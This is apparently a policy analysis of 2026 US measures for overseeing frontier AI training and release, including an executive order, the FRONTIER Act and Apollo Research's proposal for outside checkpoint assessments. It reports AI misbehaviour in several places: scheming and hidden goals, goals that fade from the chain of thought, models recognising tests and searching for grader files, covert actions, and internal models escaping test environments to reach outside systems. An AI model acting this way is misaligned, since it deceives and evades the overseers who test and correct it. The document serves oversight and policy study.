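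The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), focuses on hacking. It instructs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order sets no compute threshold, so the NSA could cover a fairly small model that is unusually good at hacking and leave out a larger one that is not.

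Developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give it access to a covered model, and help it select "trusted partners" to receive the model early. Tom's Hardware points out in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that this gives the government a say in which firms get early access. The order also creates a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. Early access could give the people who defend hospitals, banks and utilities time to fix weaknesses before attackers can use the same model to find them.

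Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, although news reports described them as a review before public release. If a developer gave a model to the government on 1 August, to trusted partners on 31 August, and to the public two weeks later, the government would have had it for 44 days before the public did.

Only the first of the three options can apply during training. A developer could ask for an assessment of a checkpoint and learn early that its finished model would probably be covered. Asking is voluntary, and the assessment would not oblige the developer to change or stop the run. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing them.

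Trump could not easily have created such a licence alone, because an executive order can impose new mandatory rules only under powers that Congress has already granted (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Within weeks, however, the administration used one of those powers to take a model off the market.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

An official told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic released them anyway. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the Commerce Department then issued an export-control directive in June. The directive ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

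Anthropic responded by disabling the models for all its customers, American and foreign, saying this was the only way to be sure of complying. Transformer argues that the government knew the directive would have this effect and wanted it. The shutdown lasted 19 days by De Mooy's count.

The government seems to have acted because it believed a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, could give unapproved users access to Fable's hacking abilities. Amazon apparently reported the jailbreak. The official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. That estimate fits Trump's order, which had already given agencies until 2 July to prioritise the cyber defence of military and national security systems.

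This is a reasonable argument for a short delay, because a few weeks of repairs could make the same model less dangerous. But it applies equally to American and foreign attackers, and the directive mentioned only foreign nationals. If the official described the aim correctly, the government used a rule about who may receive a technology to decide whether anyone should have it.

The administration asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily, and the company restricted the release for the first two weeks. This was milder than Anthropic's experience because OpenAI's customers had to wait for a new product rather than lose one they were already using. De Mooy notes that universities, health systems and banks now build on these models and had no warning that a government decision could switch one off.

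### Why commentators called it licensing

Transformer concluded that companies now need the government's permission to release a frontier model. The article accepts that some form of licensing may be necessary, since private companies should not decide alone what risks the public bears. But it criticizes the government for having no formal test or agreed threshold for danger, and for acting only after customers had started using the model. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which made it hard to know whether safety was the real motive.

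No law required companies to get permission beforehand, so this was not strictly a licence, though the difference may be small in practice. A company that has seen a competitor lose its main product after refusing a request will probably treat the next request as an order. De Mooy suggests that the companies cooperated because they expected to be worse off if they resisted. In August, ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

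The executive order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. The White House then said it would keep the framework secret, and had still not published it by 13 October. That day, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also called the system de facto licensing and asked which models it covered and who had been allowed to see the framework.

There are good reasons to keep parts of a security review secret. A detailed hacking benchmark might teach attackers something, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. De Mooy accepts this but points to export controls on encryption, where the government published the key lengths that triggered its rules while keeping its assessment methods classified. She suggests publishing the kinds of AI capability that trigger a review. A developer should be able to tell before a training run ends whether the government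 will want to review the model, which would let it plan the release date and reserve staff for the review.

She also asks for written reasons, an appeal to a different authority, and yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed and for how long. About 100 organisations had early access when she wrote in August, and the government had not said how it chose them. It had also reportedly told CAISI, its own testing body, to stop publishing its assessments of models.

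De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, after which the company may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. The order gives the government up to 30 days but has no provision for a review that is unfinished by then. The restricted release of GPT-5.6 did not settle when the period starts or what justifies extending it.

### OpenAI's framework and its deadline

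The June proposal in OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would let a developer release a model without a penalty if the review is late. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published Khan's annotated copy of the proposal two weeks later.

OpenAI wants Congress to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, more money and access to classified computers. Compulsory evaluations of the most capable models would begin once CAISI had enough expertise. CAISI could not block a release, but it would report on the model's abilities and safeguards and recommend improvements. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. A deadline for the evaluations would apply even if CAISI lacked the staff or hardware to meet it.

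Khan objects most strongly to the deadline, because the rule would be weakest when CAISI had the most work. If five developers submitted models in the same month and CAISI had the staff to evaluate only three, two models could reach the public without a full evaluation. An early House draft implied funding of about $100 million a year. Khan expects experts' salaries and classified computing to use up this money before the tests do, since running a model costs much less than training it.

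Khan would either match CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations or give CAISI a limited extension when it ran late. De Mooy, who prefers automatic release, worries that officials could otherwise delay a model indefinitely without having to justify a refusal. A law could address both concerns by allowing one short extension, with written reasons, after which the government would have to either use a formal power to block the model or allow its release. The extension would be easiest to defend when the developer had been slow to provide access.

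A developer can fairly object to a release being delayed because an agency is understaffed, since an unfinished evaluation is not evidence that a model is dangerous. But losing time and money to a delay is less harmful than a catastrophe, which, as Khan points out, disclosure and later lawsuits would not undo.

The evaluation would come too late to affect training or early internal use. OpenAI accepts that tests tied to deployment may not show governments how capabilities are developing. It therefore also proposes periodic assessments by outside organisations certified by CAISI. These would examine internal use, security and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The assessors could tell the government about a worrying run but could not stop it.

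Khan doubts that this system could work soon, because there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement and few organisations are qualified to assess it. She also questions the need for private assessors. There are roughly five frontier developers, so the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps sooner and more independently than firms that the developers pay. However, most of the expertise is inside the companies, so a government team would have to recruit from them or train its own staff.

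### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the most detailed federal bill that would cover AI training. Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced it on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). It developed from a draft called the Great American AI Act.

The bill divides developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP into three tiers. All of these developers would have to report serious safety incidents and publish a report whenever they deploy a new model. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. The "very large" tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Companies in that tier would need continuing assessment by an independent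 verification organisation, or IVO.

The bill would require a large developer to register before it could "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model. The form asks only for the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the developer would not have to describe a planned training run. The bill gives officials no power to refuse registration because a run is too risky, so registration would not amount to a training licence, though the wording suggests one. The fine for failing to register would be $10,000 a day, a small sum for a company spending billions.

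The bill would license evaluators rather than developers. The Commerce Department would license an IVO only if it was independent of the AI industry and had an adequate plan for assessing developers. The department could revoke the licence if, for example, the IVO's methods became obsolete. Because each developer would choose and pay its own IVO, the threat of losing the licence is the main protection against lenient evaluation.

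An IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough that the benefits of its models outweighed the catastrophic risks. It would report at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether the plan was adequate. The invented run would last 132 days, including reinforcement learning, so it could start and finish between two reports.

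If new information or unexpected abilities invalidated the IVO's last favourable finding, it would have to send a further report within seven days rather than wait six months. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment at any time. These provisions could bring in an evaluator before a training run ended, but only if the evaluator or the department already had a reason to look. The bill does not schedule tests at checkpoints. It would require developers' safety frameworks to cover decisions to deploy a model or use it internally, but not decisions to continue training it.

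Supporters see this flexibility as a strength. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the bill avoids writing technical standards into law, relies on the expertise of private specialists, and has the Commerce Department intervene only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Standards in a statute could soon become outdated, as happened with the fixed testing intervals in companies' own policies. But the approach depends on IVOs that do not yet exist. The duty to hire one would begin a year after the department licensed the first IVO able to do the work.

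### A power to suspend a training run

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary would first have to find that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

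The House bill's power to order a stop is narrower than the one in *Certified Safe*. The checkpoint score of 63 that gave Salvador's board grounds for a pause would not by itself justify an order. The Secretary would have to connect the model to a mass-casualty event or a billion-dollar loss that could happen soon, which would be difficult for an unfinished model in a secure data centre. Evidence that the model had escaped its test environment would be a stronger basis.

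The order would come in two stages. The Secretary could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally have a chance to respond and fix the problem before it was issued. A final order would require a written finding that stated the supporting facts, and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it by making a new finding each time.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 40 of the invented run. The developer has until day 50 to ask for a hearing, at which the government must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the developer asks on day 50, the Secretary has until day 80 to decide. The provisional order expires on day 85 unless a final order replaces it, and a final order issued that day could last until day 175. Training could therefore stop for 135 days before the Secretary had to renew the order,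 although pretraining was due to end on day 90.

A developer could challenge the law itself as unconstitutional at any time, but courts could not review the evidence for a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. The federal district court in Washington, DC, could then set the final order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Filing the case would not let training resume. This answers a question that *Certified Safe* leaves open, and it protects the public but harms a developer whose run the government stopped by mistake.

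The bill limits that burden in other ways. An order would have to state what the developer could do to get it lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it. The Secretary could also restrict only part of the work, for example by stopping training until the developer improved its security. A developer that ignored an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

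An order would normally also cover altered copies of the named model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so that a developer could not pause the original run and fine-tune a saved checkpoint instead. The developer could probably start training a separate model from scratch, unless the Secretary named that one too.

The bill's definition of a frontier model could delay the first order. It covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and that someone has made available or used in commerce. A developer could argue that the invented run was not yet producing a frontier model during its first 30 days, or even that no unreleased model qualified. The bill probably does cover models in training, because it applies to companies that have only "initiated" training and expressly lets the Secretary suspend development. Congress could avoid the dispute by defining a frontier model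 by its planned compute.

The Secretary would also need to learn of the danger in time. An IVO would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the department, and developers would have the same time to report a stolen model, a loss of control or certain deceptive behaviour by a model. Large developers would also normally summarise the risks of internal use every three months. All of these reports depend on somebody noticing a problem during ordinary work. Without required tests during the run, a dangerous ability might appear weeks before anyone looked for it.

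### Limits on the president and the states

The emergency power would also limit the government. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that section 8 would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill expressly includes the president among those officials. A developer could challenge in court any order issued on those grounds that did not follow the procedure.

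If the law had been in force in June, the Commerce Department could still have suspended Fable 5 for 19 days under a provisional order. It would have had to describe the danger, tell Anthropic how to get the order lifted, and notify Congress within three days. But officials might try to avoid these requirements by claiming a different purpose, such as keeping technology from foreigners. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of their real reason.

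The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, independent verification or incident reports. Its definition of verification includes requirements to obtain approval as a condition of training a model. States therefore probably could not license training runs, even though the federal government would not be licensing them either.

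Khan warns that under OpenAI's plan, developers may face no working rules for a time if Congress overrides state laws before the federal system is ready. The risk is smaller under the House bill, which gives officials 180 days to write the main regulations, but they could miss that deadline, and IVO assessments would start even later.

### Bills that stop at release

Senators were negotiating a different bill in September. Reuters described its terms from interviews with two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks, and Stan (2026) summarised them in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would let the government block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of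 preventing catastrophic risks.

The duty of care might influence training indirectly, because a company that ignored warning signs at a checkpoint would find it harder to show it had been careful. The power to block would apply only to release. The negotiators had not published a text or agreed how much power the government should have, and they disagreed about who should run the tests.

A separate bill to create an AI Safety Board would have provided 45 days' access to a model before its release, but opponents blocked it in September. An older proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require testing of models above a compute threshold after training and before developers could put them on the market. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Department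 of Energy would run the testing programme.

| Measure | Status in autumn 2026 | What it does during training | What it does at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | Lets a developer ask whether its model is covered | Up to 30 days' government access before trusted partners |
| OpenAI's framework | Company proposal | Periodic outside assessments, without power to stop a run | Compulsory test, but no power to block |
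| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House | Registration of large developers and a power to suspend development | Published report and a power to suspend deployment |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation | Duty of care, with an indirect effect at most | Power to block, with court review |
| AI Safety Board bill | Blocked | None reported | 45 days' access |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Proposed | None reported | Compulsory government testing |

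### Opposition and prospects

Trump's main objection is that regulation would slow American companies. In the executive order, he credits the country's lead in AI partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", so the order relies on voluntary cooperation. The Fable 5 directive is hard to reconcile with that position because it removed a leading American product from the market. A published law with time limits might have disrupted Anthropic less, but it would have given the government a permanent power that Trump says he does not want.

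Ted Cruz has influence over the Senate's bill because he chairs the Commerce Committee. Stan reports that he was working on it with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. He said their subject was catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. That scope is narrower than the House bill's and would leave out the hacking abilities that led to the Fable 5 directive. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on an AI bill before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Klobuchar insisted that any agreement require developers to test their models with government experts.

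Patrick Hedger, policy director of NetChoice, which represents technology companies, said the audits in the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The concern about secrets is serious because an IVO could see the unredacted records of several competitors. The House bill lets developers impose security rules on IVOs and remove sensitive details from public reports.

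The point about entrepreneurs is less convincing for the July bill. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would face neither the audits nor the IVO, even if it trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Its main duties would be to publish a report at deployment and to disclose serious incidents. The emergency power would still apply to it, because a small company could also train a dangerous model.

In the autumn, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with some parts also referred to the science committee. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The members elected in November 2026 could reintroduce it, but it would have to go through the committees again, and Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

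The executive order does not expire when the Congress ends, so the government can keep reviewing models under its unpublished framework until Trump or a later president revokes the order. The government also still has the export-control powers it used against Fable 5.

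## Apollo Research's proposal for outside assessment of training runs

None of the American measures requires outsiders to examine a model at set points during training. In July 2026 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposed that developers invite outsiders to assess their training runs without waiting for a law. Its proposal, *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), describes how these assessors could study post-training in depth, using intermediate checkpoints, training data and records of how the developer responded to warning signs.

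A law could make these assessments compulsory, but Apollo Research doubts that one will come in time, so its proposal relies on developers agreeing to them. The proposal gives assessors no power to stop a run. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in persuading developers to accept them.

### Why the final checkpoint may not be enough

The main concern is scheming, which Apollo Research defines as an AI covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend and deliberately hiding its intentions or abilities from them. The goals have to stay fairly stable across tasks, so a single lie to a customer would not count. The most worrying goals could lead to a loss of human control, for example if the model passed them on to its successor.

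A model with a hidden goal could escape detection at its final checkpoint only under two conditions. It would have to judge well when to misbehave, so that it did nothing alarming while its developers could catch it. Its reasoning would also have to be too hard to follow for researchers to predict what it would do in other circumstances, which could happen by accident because training can make a model's reasoning harder to read. If either condition failed, testers could find strong evidence of the goal.

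Testing earlier helps only if the model shows signs of its goal during training and those signs weaken before the end. If the signs lasted, a final test would find them, and if they never appeared, earlier tests would miss them too. Apollo Research says it is "very uncertain" whether scheming is substantially easier to detect during training, but it considers this likely and thinks outside assessments would be worthwhile even if it were only plausible.

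Signs of an unwanted goal might fade during reinforcement learning. Suppose a model has acquired such a goal and scores better when it hides it. At first the model may need to work out how to do this, and may do so openly in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. With practice it may need fewer words, particularly if the training penalises length. The developer might also notice the alarming passages and train the model to write more acceptable ones. The final model could then have the same goal and a harmless-looking chain of thought.

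Researchers have good evidence that models can deceive people in artificial situations. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) cites the organisation's 2024 finding that frontier models can scheme in controlled settings. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), on joint work with Apollo, reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic took covert actions, meaning they deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to a task. OpenAI's o3 did this in 13% of tests. But Apollo acknowledges that schemers have not yet emerged "in the wild", so nobody knows for certain how to test for one.

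Indirect evidence supports the claim that signs appear during training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI on graders, the people or programs that score a model's attempts. As reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions. Seeking a good score differs from hiding a goal, but the finding shows that a related tendency can grow during reinforcement learning.

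There is less evidence that the signs fade. The closest experiment comes from the same 2025 research on covert actions. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical GPT-5. Later safety training suppressed the sabotage, but it returned under adversarial prompts. Training can therefore hide a goal without removing it. However, the researchers had planted this goal themselves and could still bring it out after the safety training, so the experiment does not show that a naturally arising goal would be easier to see at an earlier checkpoint.

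### Why outsiders should look

Developers already monitor their own runs. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company tracks signs of misaligned behaviour throughout reinforcement learning and uses them to help decide whether to continue or modify training. Apollo Research worries that developers look mainly for problems that make a model less capable or less pleasant to use. A well-hidden goal might cause neither problem. The teams responsible for a model's behaviour are also already rushed.

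A developer that did search thoroughly would still have trouble proving it, because it would have to publish valuable secrets to show that no checkpoint had been gaming its training. An outside assessor could see the evidence privately and publish only the conclusion. If more than one company took part, assessors could also build expertise on scheming by working with each of them.

### Tests on checkpoints

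Apollo Research proposes three kinds of assessment, which differ in what the assessor examines. A checkpoint test reveals the least about how the developer works, because the assessor sees only the model's behaviour, not the training data or methods. It can show whether a tendency such as seeking power or pursuing long-term goals appeared during training and later disappeared. Apollo would also track ordinary faults such as ignoring instructions, but a rise and fall in these is weaker evidence of scheming.

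The developer can run a fixed set of tests supplied by the evaluator and return complete records of what each checkpoint did. Apollo thinks companies should start trying this immediately. Alternatively, the developer can let the evaluator question the checkpoints directly. Apollo prefers this because the evaluator can follow up an odd answer with a new test.

Periodic tests could still miss a warning sign. Suppose a sign is visible for ten days of the hypothetical run's six weeks of reinforcement learning, and the evaluator tests a checkpoint every 14 days. If the timing is random, the evaluator has about a 71% chance of testing while the sign is visible. If the developer has kept the checkpoints from between tests, the evaluator can reduce the risk of missing the sign by going back to test them.

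The main secret at risk is the model's raw chain of thought. A competitor with enough of it could train a model to imitate the original. Apollo Research calls this kind of information "diffuse", meaning it is valuable only in bulk. The evaluator could therefore work on machines the developer controls, with a limit on how much data can leave them. If the developer runs the tests, it has to run an outsider's code on its own systems. Apollo suggests having AI coding agents scan that code first.

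These protections are for the developer, but Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need to keep some of their tests secret from developers. A developer that runs the tests will normally see the questions and could train later checkpoints to do well on them. The evaluator could use new questions each time, but then it would be harder to tell whether a change in the score came from the model or the test. The developer would also choose which checkpoints to test, unless the evaluator could check them against records of the run, such as the hashes in Shavit's scheme.

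### Inspecting the training data

A test can show that a model games its training in an artificial situation, but not whether it did so during the real run. If it did, and received a high score for it, the training was rewarding the model for scheming. To find out, an assessor has to look at what went into training. Apollo Research lists three types of material, from least to most sensitive:

- examples that the developer trained the model to imitate;
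- the tasks used in reinforcement learning, and the models that score the attempts;
- records of the attempts themselves.

The data can also help explain where a fault came from. If one bad set of examples taught the model to game its training, the developer can probably remove those examples and avoid the mistake next time. If hundreds of tasks each rewarded the behaviour slightly, the fault will be much harder to fix. Apollo Research worries that a company's own staff will be under pressure to conclude that a fault is easy to fix.

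An inspection exposes more valuable secrets. To understand the records of attempts, for example, the assessor may need to know how the developer's reinforcement learning works. The assessor could pass this on to a competitor in a few sentences, even if no data could leave the building. Apollo calls such information "concentrated", and the usual protection is a confidentiality agreement. Apollo notes that financial auditors and chip factories already handle secrets of similar value. But auditors have established professional rules, and companies are often legally required to hire them.

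For early trials, Apollo Research suggests that developers share only the data produced between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. In the hypothetical run, a model might rarely mention its grader on day 20 of reinforcement learning but mention it often by day 23. The developer would share only those three days of data out of 42. The assessor might find what had changed, but could miss a cause that had been building since the first week.

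Assessors could also practise on an old run whose secrets have lost some of their value. Or the assessor could write instructions for an AI model to search the data for signs of gaming, and the developer could run the search and return only the scores. This would reveal little, but the assessor would have to trust the scores. Apollo thinks assessors would almost certainly need some raw data to improve their instructions, so it suggests releasing the examples with the highest scores, or those on which different scoring models disagree.

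### Reviewing the developer's decisions

Developers often intervene during a training run. They may add data, fix a faulty task, or resume from an earlier checkpoint with a change. As a result, even someone who had read all the training data might misunderstand how the final model came about. For a process review, the developer would record each intervention and what it had noticed that led to it.

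Apollo Research is concerned about the combined effect of these decisions. A developer might find threatening remarks in a model's chain of thought, go back to an earlier checkpoint and add examples of more acceptable reasoning. One such correction may be reasonable, but after ten the developer has in effect been selecting for a chain of thought that does not alarm its staff. The final chain of thought might look clean because the threatening tendency has gone, or because the model no longer writes it down. An assessor who knew about the ten corrections would trust the clean result less.

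Apollo expects these reviews to be much easier to arrange than data inspections, since a developer could remove sensitive details from the log before sharing it. Different companies could use the same format. The log would be hard to judge, because nobody yet knows how much correction is acceptable. Assessors would probably need logs from many runs to find out. The developer also writes the log and has a reason to understate how often it intervened, so an assessor would want to compare the log with the saved checkpoints.

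### What a checkpoint result can tell an evaluator

A checkpoint is an unfinished model, and a later checkpoint may behave differently. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a network in 3 of 10 runs. In May, it reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10.

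Ten runs are too few to establish that the newer checkpoint was better at hacking. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the 20 runs, the two results would have differed by at least three about 37% of the time. Whether the difference reflects a real improvement or luck, an authority that relied only on the April result could have badly underestimated the model it was about to approve.

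A low score can also reflect weak elicitation. An early checkpoint may not follow instructions reliably, so an evaluator may have to fine-tune it or write special prompts to measure what it can do. The evaluator then has to decide whether those preparations are a fair substitute for the remaining training.

UK AISI suggests testing again when a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks. This trigger is better suited to testing for capabilities than for hidden goals, because a model could begin to game its training without scoring higher on them.

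Another problem with tests for hidden goals is that the model may recognise them. Apollo Research (2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to tell testing from real use and adapt behaviour accordingly, for instance by acting more safely. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn (2025), reports evaluation awareness rates in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for the file that would grade them.

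These rates can be misleading because they depend on what the model writes down. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of the tests, or might be equally aware and mention it less. Forkast thinks the data support the second explanation. If so, this would be a small example of the fading that Apollo expects during training, although it compares two models rather than two stages of one run.

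A model that recognises a test can behave better or worse than it would in real use. In the 2025 research by OpenAI and Apollo, special training reduced o3's covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. But The Decoder reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed mentions of testing from a model's chain of thought, so some of the improvement may have come from better recognition of tests. In a later study, however, OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about what a test or grader wanted were more likely to respect warnings in real use than in comparable tests.

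The same study found that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. An evaluator might therefore be able to tell which of two models was safer without knowing exactly how often either would misbehave. This is encouraging for Apollo's plan to compare checkpoints, but the comparison works best if both checkpoints are about equally good at recognising tests. If recognition improves during reinforcement learning, a fall in bad behaviour could mean only that the later checkpoint is better at detecting tests and behaves well during them. The early checkpoints' results would then be a more accurate guide to their behaviour in real use, which is a further reason to test them.

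Some researchers doubt that tests for scheming are rigorous enough to support strong conclusions about any model, whether or not it has finished training. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report in which UK AISI criticised many of these tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses or control conditions. The researchers who design such tests reply that extreme scenarios show what a model can do, even if they don't prove that it will misbehave in ordinary use.

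Checkpoints could help with part of this criticism. An evaluator can give the same test to two neighbouring checkpoints, use the earlier one as a control, and search the training data used between them for the cause of any difference in results. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes a simpler comparison for GPT-5.5, in which Apollo compared a representative final checkpoint with previous checkpoints and older models. Such comparisons could make a result less dependent on one striking anecdote, though they would not make an unrealistic scenario more realistic.

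### Why Apollo expects no delay

Tests before release delay a product because they need a final or nearly final model. Apollo Research expects training-run assessments to avoid this delay, since evaluators can study saved checkpoints while training continues. Apollo would not link the assessments to the release schedule in the early years, because the main benefit would come from building expertise.

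This is reasonable for a voluntary study because the assessor has no deadline and the developer can release the model before the assessor has finished. The last checkpoints are closest to the model that people will use, but little or no training remains in which to study them. An authority that wanted their results before allowing the model into use would have to delay the model or accept an incomplete assessment.

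Staff would also have to spend time preparing the data, keeping the log and answering the assessor's questions, and Apollo says that the relevant teams are short of time. It doubts that developers would save enough money to make up for this. An assessor might catch an expensive mistake in the training data, but developers are already good at finding mistakes that make their models less capable. A company would therefore need some other reason to take part, such as public pressure or a sincere concern about scheming.

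In November, OpenAI agreed to a pilot with Apollo that covers training checkpoints, training data and records of interventions, according to the terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

A month earlier, Apollo Research had listed four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to continue developing frontier AI safely. They concern subversion, which means undermining the methods for aligning or controlling a model or its successors:

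- training did not reward subversion;
- strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it;
- the model never attempted it during internal use;
- the developer would detect any reasoning about it.

Data inspections provide evidence for the claim about training, and checkpoint tests provide evidence for the claim about the model's tendencies. A process review can show whether the developer has made subversive reasoning harder to detect. The claim about internal use needs different evidence, such as records of what the model did for the company's staff. These claims could serve as conditions for continuing a training run if an authority had the power to stop it when a developer could not support one of them. Apollo's July proposal would supply some of the evidence but would not create that power.

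### The argument from the summer's incidents

In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) used that summer's security incidents to argue for earlier and deeper access. It contends that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the incidents, because they arose much earlier in development. Hobbhahn had made a similar point in July, according to Axios, writing on X that a smart misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests.

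Apollo is right about the timing. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* notes that the incidents OpenAI disclosed in July involved internal models never released to the public. Anthropic later found that an early version of one of its models had gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January.

It is less certain that testing earlier checkpoints would have prevented these incidents. Some of the harm occurred during testing, so an outsider who ran similar tests in a poorly isolated environment might have caused the same kind of incident. An evaluator who saw only the model's answers would also have been unlikely to notice that the environment was connected to the internet. Apollo Research says that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. It therefore asks for embedded evaluators with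 the same access as employees, which goes well beyond the checkpoint tests it wanted developers to start with in July.

Anthropic's experience gives some support to this broader request. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests but missed another set in which the model also had internet access. It found that set in August, while collecting material to share with METR, and discovered the January incident there. An outside review can evidently lead a company to look more carefully at its own records. But this discovery came seven months after the incident. An assessor who had noticed the incident at the time would still have needed Anthropic's agreement to stop the tests.

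## OpenAI's pauses and its safety cases for training runs

OpenAI twice halted reinforcement learning on its most advanced models in the summer and early autumn of 2026. In September it published guidelines for deciding whether such a run should continue. The company itself decided when to stop and resume, so its pauses are a practical example of a gate during training that the developer controls.

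### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

The first pause that summer affected a model's use rather than its training. Some employees had been using the model, which was trained to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model failed in ways that tests before deployment had missed, so the company suspended access. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions, and then restored limited access.

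The Hugging Face incident in July led to wider restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for jobs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. Staff then checked each job before letting it resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test their defences and monitor more of what the models did.

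OpenAI had a second reason to slow down, because on 7 August it had decided that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity. Its 2025 framework already required safeguards during development for any model at that level.

The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. OpenAI first wanted to use smaller training runs and tests to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that the model would behave as intended. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that in mid-August many other jobs were still waiting for more secure environments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level.

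The hold resembled a licence requirement at the start of a run, because the run could not go ahead until the smaller experiments had produced enough evidence. But the August post did not specify what results would be enough, so outsiders had no published standard for judging when the hold should end.

In *OpenAI押注Astra*, 董 cites a TIME report that OpenAI also found a new safety problem while training another unreleased model and paused that run until new safeguards were in place. That pause may have been part of the wider one in August.

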